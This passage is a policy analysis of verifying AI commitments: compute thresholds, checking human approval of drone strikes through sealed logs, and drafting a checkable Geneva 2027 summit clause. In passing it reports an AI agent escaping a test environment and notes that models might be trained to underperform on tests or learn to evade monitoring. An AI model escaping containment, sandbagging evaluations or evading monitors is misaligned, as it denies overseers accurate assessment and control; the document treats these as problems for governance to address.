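Developers can also improve a finished model without a large training run, by training it further on a narrow task (post-training) or letting it use more compute on each answer. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the future danger to come from these methods. A company could comply fully with the sample rule and still make an existing model far more dangerous.

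One reply is to extend the rules to post-training and large-scale use. The draft treaty does this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is a hundredth of the sample threshold. At the speed assumed above, 100 chips would reach that limit in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a cluster of that size fits inside a 12-meter container.

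## Why pledges on military AI are harder to check

Measuring compute is the main way to check commitments on frontier models, but it reveals little about how an army uses AI. Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, and the chip that guides a drone fits inside the drone. The pledge that governments discuss most concerns whether a person decides to use force, which a power meter cannot detect.

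### One weapon, two settings

Two armed drones can have the same airframe, cameras and missiles and differ only in their software. One fires when an operator tells it to, while the other picks a target and fires by itself. The physicist Jürgen Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). Armies would find an inspection of their control software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that this is much quicker than building another missile.

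Nuclear inspectors had an easier task. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has no equivalent physical measurement that trained experts on both sides would accept.

A drone that waits for approval may still leave the person approving very little to decide. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a good but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its bad advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. According to a UN special rapporteur's report cited by Just Security, Israel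 has used AI tools in Gaza with limited human oversight. Two armies could therefore have the same weapon and software but differ in how much a human decides.

Governments also disagree about the standard. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". But Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan think the law of war already requires such control, while the United States sees it only as useful guidance.

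### What outsiders could ask to see

| Evidence | Who would see it | Why a military would resist | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Everyone | It helps an enemy predict how commanders will fight | Reducing misunderstanding |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | The owner's lawyers, and others only by agreement | They describe a weapon's effects and limits | Reducing misunderstanding |
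| Test and training records | Inspectors or a partner government | They show when the system fails | Some help in detecting violations |
| Logs of attacks | An international body, months later | They show tactics, sensor quality and possible war crimes | Detecting violations |
| Notice of exercises | Neighbors, and observers if invited | Observers learn tactics and readiness | Reducing misunderstanding |
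| Incident hotline | The other government | A call may mean admitting a fault | Reducing misunderstanding |

The right-hand column matters because people often present all six as ways to check a pledge. A hotline can prevent a war that neither side wants, but it produces no evidence that anyone kept a pledge.

### Measures that could detect a violation

The most developed proposal gives up on judging weapons in advance and checks attacks afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, outlined it for a group of scientists who want to ban autonomous weapons, and Altmann returned to it in 2024. They assume a treaty that still allows remotely controlled weapons and creates an international body to check their use. The scheme has five steps:

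1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves the images on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records that it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
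3. A device called a "glass box", because its design is public, stores each hash with the time. The station also sends its code to the weapon's box, which shows that the two were in contact. The times show whether the order came before the shot.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the codes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, at random or because of a suspicion, and ask for the records. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the files.

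Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. He would exempt automatic close-range defenses such as the American Phalanx gun.

A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that the army fitted a glass box to every weapon. A government could keep some drones off the register. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and he suggests watching for outward signs of it, such as a force reacting faster than people can or a swarm splitting into more groups than any plausible number of operators could direct.

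Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, would instead inspect only part of each weapon in advance. For a drone, inspectors would examine the subsystem that releases weapons and trace where its commands come from. The drone passes if commands can come only from a source that inspectors have traced to a human, and fails if they can come from a closed part of the drone that may contain AI. The inspectors would keep a hash of the code they examined so they could tell on a later visit whether it had changed.

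This protects most of the drone's secrets, but it probably requires new designs, because the parts of existing weapons are too closely connected to separate. Opening a subsystem to inspectors also makes it easier to hack. Inspectors can't tell from a changed hash whether the army has cheated or fixed a bug. Lamberth and Scharre warn that continuous monitoring of this kind could backfire if a routine update just before a conflict looked like a violation.

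*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers building a rule into a drone's chip so that the drone could prove it needs a human's approval, but calls the idea speculative. Nobody has yet turned such a rule into something a chip can test, or found a way to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins.

A cruder solution is to ban something visible. Altmann thinks a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mountings. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up. Lamberth and Scharre give the narrower example of banning all small armed drones, regardless of what their software can do. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile, not just the nuclear-armed ones. The drawback is that armies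 also lose weapons nobody objected to.

### Measures that only reduce misunderstanding

Confidence-building measures are steps governments take to avoid an accidental war, mostly by sharing information and warning each other. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed adapting these Cold War tools to AI. *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for CNAS, a Washington think tank, has the fullest list. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, extended the idea to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It suggested that governments add such measures to existing commitments, including the American declaration of 2023.

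Some of the measures require little more than publishing documents. The United States encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons, but it does not share its reviews of particular ones. CNAS proposes a similar approach to testing, in which a military would explain how it tests AI systems without releasing the results. Sharing its methods might discourage others from rushing untested systems into service. It might also help a rival build weapons that work better, and CNAS leaves open whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous than an accident-prone one.

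Military exercises offer a little more evidence. Altmann wants states to accept observers at maneuvers, as European states already do for conventional forces. Observers could count the drones in the air and the people controlling them, but an army that planned to cheat would keep the autonomous mode switched off while being observed.

CNAS also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and aircraft, modeled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Governments would agree, for example, how a crewless ship should behave near a foreign warship. Even without access to the ship's code, the other navy could see whether the ship followed the rules, but not whether a human was in charge. Earlier agreements suggest the benefit would be modest. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and CNAS notes that encounters between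 American and Chinese forces have continued to go wrong despite agreements in 1998 and 2014.

When one government explains an accident to another over a hotline, such as the one between Washington and Beijing, the government receiving the call still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Fujimoto and Benz think this is especially difficult with AI, because a system's owner may be unable to explain why it failed or to promise that it won't fail again.

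### A pledge that a human approves every strike

Suppose two rivals promise that a human will approve every strike, a stricter promise than the understanding Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. One carries out 1,000 drone strikes in a year and says it kept the promise. The other doubts this and asks for evidence.

Manuals and doctrine would persuade the rival least, because they show only what soldiers are supposed to do, and a government can publish one rule and practice another. They are more useful as evidence against a government, since a manual that explains how to launch attacks without approval would be hard to dismiss.

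Test records are somewhat better. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive trials in its autonomous mode, and that a program on that scale would be hard to hide. But the rival would still wonder what the trials were for if the records showed hundreds of them, or what the army had left out if they showed none.

Inspecting a drone's firing controls would convince a rival only about how that drone worked on that day. The rival would still have to worry about the other drones and the next software update.

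Sealed logs are the strongest evidence. Suppose no human approved 10 of the 1,000 strikes, and inspectors ask for the records of 100 strikes chosen at random. Each of the 10 has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 10 are left out is about 0.9^10, or 35%. The inspectors therefore have about a 65% chance of picking at least one strike with no genuine record of approval. If they ask for 200 records, the chance rises to about 89%. These figures assume that every strike left a sealed record. The rival would also have to trust the inspectors, because it would not see the videos itself.

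The logs might still not settle the argument. Suppose they show that five operators approved 300 strikes in one hour, so each operator had an average of one minute per strike. The army has kept its promise as worded, but the rival could reasonably object that nobody can examine a target properly in a minute. The promise doesn't specify how much thought an approval requires, so no evidence can show whether the operators gave enough.

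Gubrud and Altmann try to close this gap with a stricter standard. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and the operator might have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to fire. Inspectors could look for the two actions in a log, but they could not see whether the commander had formed an independent judgment.

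### Are promises that nobody can check worth having?

Skeptics point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that states have notoriously violated it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and often has civilian uses. CNAS warns that a country that gave up a useful weapon because it trusted a code of conduct would be exposed if others cheated, and that democracies are often more likely to comply.

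The nuclear record partly supports the skeptics. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, but significant failures in the weaker systems that came before. He is optimistic, with qualifications, about verifying the development of AI models that need a great deal of compute, which is a different problem from verifying a drone's settings.

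Defenders of unverified pledges also have precedents. Gubrud and Altmann observe that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any compliance measures. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that governments restrain themselves mainly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Written rules helped because they made clear what restraint each side should expect. According to an article in Lawfare, governments without agreed rules also lack the language for "naming and shaming" those who behave badly.

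But fear of retaliation deters violations only if the victim would notice them. Doctors can recognize a laser eye injury and soldiers can recognize a gas attack, but the survivors of a missile strike can't tell whether a human approved it. The successful bans are therefore weaker precedents for a pledge on human control than they appear. They also covered weapons of limited military value, which Lamberth and Scharre say governments are most willing to give up. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, could offer a speed advantage. Altmann points out that against an equal opponent, an army can lose its target or its own drone in the seconds a human needs to decide.

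A pledge that nobody can check is most likely to hold where leaders want to keep control anyway. The clearest case is the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no president would lightly leave to software. But Horowitz thinks a government afraid of losing its leaders in a surprise attack might prefer an automatic response even there. The pledge is least likely to hold in fast combat between equally matched forces, where breaking it would bring the largest advantage.

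More checking would help, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds that any agreement that includes monitoring involves the familiar conflict between openness and security. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. For instance, hiding sensitive details from inspectors leaves doubts that opponents at home can use to demand more intrusive checks.

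Verification does not usually require perfect evidence, however. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to stop the other side from benefiting. By that standard, a few unapproved strikes matter less than a whole force built to fight without people, which would be much harder to conceal. Altmann also notes that governments have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable to hide other reasons for opposing it.

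Armies could start sealing their attack records before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the codes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is genuine. A government that expects false accusations would have its own reason to take part, because it could prove that an operator ordered a particular strike.

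## What a successor declaration would have to contain

Governments will next have a chance to agree on an AI commitment that others can check at the Geneva AI Summit on June 21 and 22, 2027, the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The hosts' priorities are to use AI to spread prosperity and to make sure that people use it safely and responsibly.

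### The summit in Geneva

The Swiss foreign ministry is organizing the summit with the department responsible for communications, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the budget at nearly 6 million Swiss francs. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate and will help shape the summit's outcomes.

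Preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit began in April 2026 with a closed roundtable and a call for written proposals, which drew 52 substantive replies, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss organization that helped run the consultation, suggested presenting working tools from Swiss researchers and companies alongside a political text. Public "Road to Geneva" events will precede the summit.

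Swiss officials have described their aims for the 2027 summit differently over time. In February 2026, President Guy Parmelin wanted to concentrate on international law and build commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) reported that officials were still emphasizing international law and fundamental rights in June. In July, the minister Albert Rösti said that AI governance must be operational, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The two priorities published in August mention neither international law nor global rules. The hosts may have softened their language to attract more signatories, or they may have left these aims out to keep the web page short.

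The Trump administration does not appear to have said whether it will attend the summit or sign. Trade could affect that decision, as it may have in New Delhi, because Trump imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed that November to lower it to 15%. No public evidence links the tariffs to the summit.

The hosts also have to decide how to treat a new UN deadline. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). When he spoke to reporters at the close, he asked only that they "begin discussions", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December,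 so his successor will have to hold governments to either version. The Geneva summit falls five months before the one-year deadline. Many governments will therefore want it to contribute to the UN framework, but the United States would probably not sign a declaration that explicitly links to that framework.

### Six elements of a checkable commitment

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, shows what a checkable commitment contains:

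- *A defined activity.* The two governments limited the deployment of particular missiles, bombers and warheads.
- *A threshold.* Each could deploy 1,550 warheads.
- *A declaration of facts.* Twice a year, each gave the other figures on its forces.
- *Access for someone independent.* Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases.
- *A body that judges.* A joint commission discussed disputes, but neither government could outvote the other, so each remained the judge of the other's conduct.
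- *A consequence.* Either could respond in kind or leave. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sharing its own data.

The table scores four AI declarations against these elements, with two points for "yes" and one for "partly".

| Element | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 | A Coruña, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined activity | Partly: policies on frontier AI | No | Yes: training, records, risk assessments | Yes: evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms |
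| Threshold | No | No | No | No: "frontier models" has no definition |
| Declaration of facts | Partly: more openness from companies | No | Partly: sharing information where security allows | Partly: disclosure, with no date or recipient |
| Independent access | No | No | Partly: "exploring" visits | Partly: "where appropriate" |
| Body that judges | No | No | No | Partly: national authorities oversee safety standards |
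| Consequence | No | No | No | No |
| Points out of 12 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The scores involve judgment, and another reader might give A Coruña a point less for its cautious verbs. But none of the four contains a threshold or a consequence, even on a generous reading. Guterres's proposal has the same gaps. He listed transparency requirements, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight, but didn't say which models they would apply to or what would happen to a developer that refused.

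The score measures only whether anyone could show that a signatory had broken a commitment, so a declaration with a low score can still be worthwhile. The governments at Bletchley mainly wanted to agree that the danger existed, and they did.

### The dispute over thresholds

A threshold determines which models a commitment covers, and the leading companies disagree about how to set one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and as a basis for shared safety standards.

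Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and notes the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. That is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which carries the same information.

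Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits on this and other measures. They would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

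Perplexity has an advantage over compute, the usual basis for thresholds, because it reflects improvements in efficiency. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to enforce than a lower one, but it would have missed these models.

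Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes these drawbacks.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as writing code and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet it scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

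Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

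Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody games the measure. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models divide text into pieces differently, which changes their scores. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000, but the first divides it into 1,300 pieces and the second into 1,000. The first model's loss per piece is 1.54 and the second's is 2.00, so their perplexities are 4.7 and 7.4.

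An independent tester could solve that problem by using the same passages for every model and counting the loss per character. The tester could also catch a company that lied about its figures. But a company could still game the test by altering its model, because the altered model really would be worse at predicting text.

Kaplan wants to track loss together with a trained model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for other measures, so their positions are closer than the dispute suggests. However, Kaplan's additions are harder to check from outside. Inspectors can estimate compute from chips and electricity, but only insiders can see how much a model speeds up Anthropic's research.

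How precise the threshold must be depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the company must stop training, a wrong threshold could cost it billions of dollars or let a dangerous model through. Covering a few harmless models is a minor expense if the company only has to allow an outside test. Governments could therefore start with a rough threshold that requires testing for any model that meets either a compute measure or an ability measure. If a company disguised a model's result on one measure, the model would still be tested if it met the other.

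### A Paris Call clause, rewritten

Rewriting the Paris Call's clause on outside testing shows how much difference the missing elements would make. In the text published by Government.nl, developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing practices. The version below contains all six elements, with illustrative numbers.

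> 1. Developers will let an independent evaluator test each frontier model before they release it or use it for their own research.
> 2. A frontier model is one that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, counting reinforcement learning, or that scores within ten points of the best released model on a common set of tests.
> 3. At least 45 days before release or research use, the developer will give its national authority the model's training compute, test results, known risks and any serious incidents during training.
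> 4. For the next 30 days, an evaluator appointed by the authority will have access to the model, with and without its safeguards, and to the records that support the developer's disclosures.
> 5. Within 15 days after that, the authority will publish its decision on whether the developer has kept this commitment, with reasons.
> 6. If the developer has not kept it, the signatory governments will not buy the model until it does.

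The clause covers research use because companies keep powerful models to themselves for months. Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of anything the company has released. A rule about release alone would not yet cover any of them. But research use has no clear starting date. Engineers try out a model while they are still training it, so governments would have to define the start more precisely, perhaps as the first time the model works on code for its successor.

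The ability test changes as the most advanced models improve, so it won't become outdated as a fixed number would. But it requires a common set of tests, which the international network of testing institutes would have to agree on and keep secret from developers. A company might also train a model to do badly on them. The evaluator's access to the training records and to the model without its safeguards would make this riskier.

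A government can stop buying a product without a new law, though procurement rules may limit its freedom to do so. Losing government sales is a modest penalty for a company that sells mostly to private customers. A bigger weakness is that a developer could fail to declare a model. An authority would then depend on whistleblowers and on the methods for finding undeclared training runs.

### What the United States has accepted from inspectors

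American governments have often agreed to intrusive checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to an American one in Magna, Utah. The Senate approved that treaty by 93 votes to 5, and New START by 71 to 26. In both cases Moscow accepted the same checks, and no international body could rule against Washington.

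The Chemical Weapons Convention went further by letting international inspectors into private American factories. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with the support of the American chemical industry, but barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention is the closest precedent for outside evaluation of a company such as OpenAI, and it suggests that an American signature would come with similar exceptions.

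Talks on biological weapons had the opposite result. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected it, which ended the negotiations. Its envoy, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch violators, because a small laboratory can be used for medicine or weapons, and that visits would expose biodefense work and trade secrets. The American drug industry had also opposed routine visits. Supporters of the protocol replied that imperfect checks would still make cheating harder and more expensive.

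Mahley's objections apply even more strongly to AI, since software is easier to hide than a laboratory and easier to steal during a visit. But the companies' attitude is different, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed a text supporting outside evaluation, at least where they consider it appropriate.

President Trump reopened the question of verifying the ban on biological weapons in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025. He said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The administration does not appear to have published a design for the system or said what data it would use or who would run it. Software could search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for suspicious patterns, but inspectors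 would still have to visit laboratories.

The 2025 proposal is weak evidence that Trump would accept checks on American AI companies, because it concerned weapons the United States says it gave up decades ago. It does show that he can support a proposal that uses the words "verification" and "UN" when he presents the idea as his own.

### Which elements Washington might sign

The chances below are estimates for the Trump administration. They assume that the text endorses no UN body.

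| Element | Version with the best chance | Version it would probably refuse | Chance of the better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined activity | Testing models for use in cyberattacks or biological weapons | Broad duties on fairness or the environment | Good |
| Threshold | A trigger for testing, which each government applies itself | A limit on how capable models may become | Fair |
| Declaration of facts | Confidential reports to the developer's own government | Reports to an international body | Good |
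| Independent access | American evaluators, with allies repeating some tests | Foreign inspectors with access to code | Fair |
| Body that judges | A national authority | An international institution | Fair |
| Consequence | Each government decides what it buys | Loss of access to foreign markets | Poor |

The administration's voluntary 30-day reviews of new models already give it much of what the redrafted clause would require. Technology executives also signed an agreement with Trump in September 2026, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. Altman calls the agreement the White House Accords and has said that a discussion of perplexity could advance its goals. American negotiators could therefore present a Geneva commitment as an extension of the president's own policy.

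Publishing the results would be harder. The administration has kept its reviews secret, and an authority that explains a decision also reveals what a model can do. The authority could publish the decision and share the details only with governments whose testers have security clearance.

The consequence is the biggest obstacle. President Macron said in a video message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. That would give the Call force, but it would mostly affect American companies, and Washington might respond with threats, as it did over shipping fees. A promise about each government's own purchases would be less provocative, but the Trump administration might still refuse to promise to stop buying from an American company, especially for the military.

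The complete clause probably has little chance of an American signature before 2029. A version that drops the purchasing rule and lets national authorities do the judging has a fair chance. That version would score about ten of the twelve points, twice as many as the Paris Call.

### Four ways to build it

*An opt-in annex* would contain the strict clause, so every government could sign the general declaration and those that wanted to do more could also sign the annex. The United States could sign the declaration without blocking the annex. The smaller session on testing at Bletchley is a precedent. Governments might sign only the declaration, enjoy the publicity and ignore the annex. Switzerland could reduce this risk by publishing the two lists of signatories side by side.

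Governments could also leave *the checks to national bodies*. American testers would examine American models and British testers British ones, using the same methods. This fits the administration's view of sovereignty better than any international inspectorate would. But it would only be reporting unless a second institute repeated a random sample of the tests, because other governments would otherwise have to take the American center's word for the results. The UN's scientific panel found that AI models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Local testers are best placed to examine models in these languages, so poorer countries could contribute too. Many would first need money and training, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for that purpose.

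*Company commitments* need no government's signature and can survive a change of president. Their usual weakness is that a company can drop them, but buyers can fix this by writing them into contracts. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a "kill switch" for emergencies and says that the ability to cut off a model "has to be a condition of the sale". A government could likewise write the outside test into its contracts, and a court could then enforce it against the supplier even though the declaration itself had no legal force. Barbados alone has little bargaining power, so small countries would do better to agree on common contract terms.

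Finally, *a smaller group could start alone*. Macron said in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, about twice the number of countries on the November 10 list. Those governments could adopt the strict clause without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Their evaluators would still need permission to test American models, but they would gain experience with the procedure, and a later American administration could join something that already worked. Pax Silica attracted members by offering access to technology, and a testing group could offer early warnings about dangerous models.

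The designs work best together. The general declaration in Geneva could be mild enough for the United States to sign, with an annex in which a smaller group of governments accepted national checks and common contract terms. At first, this would leave the United States, which has the most important companies, outside those commitments. But if governments put them in the main text, they would probably lose the American signature and still gain no access to those companies.

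The hosts would have to start soon, because the few weeks EU officials spent on the New Delhi text would not be enough to agree on a threshold, an evaluator's access and a common set of tests. Swiss officials could use the Road to Geneva events to let the testing institutes try the procedure on one released model, so that ministers could see its cost and results in June.
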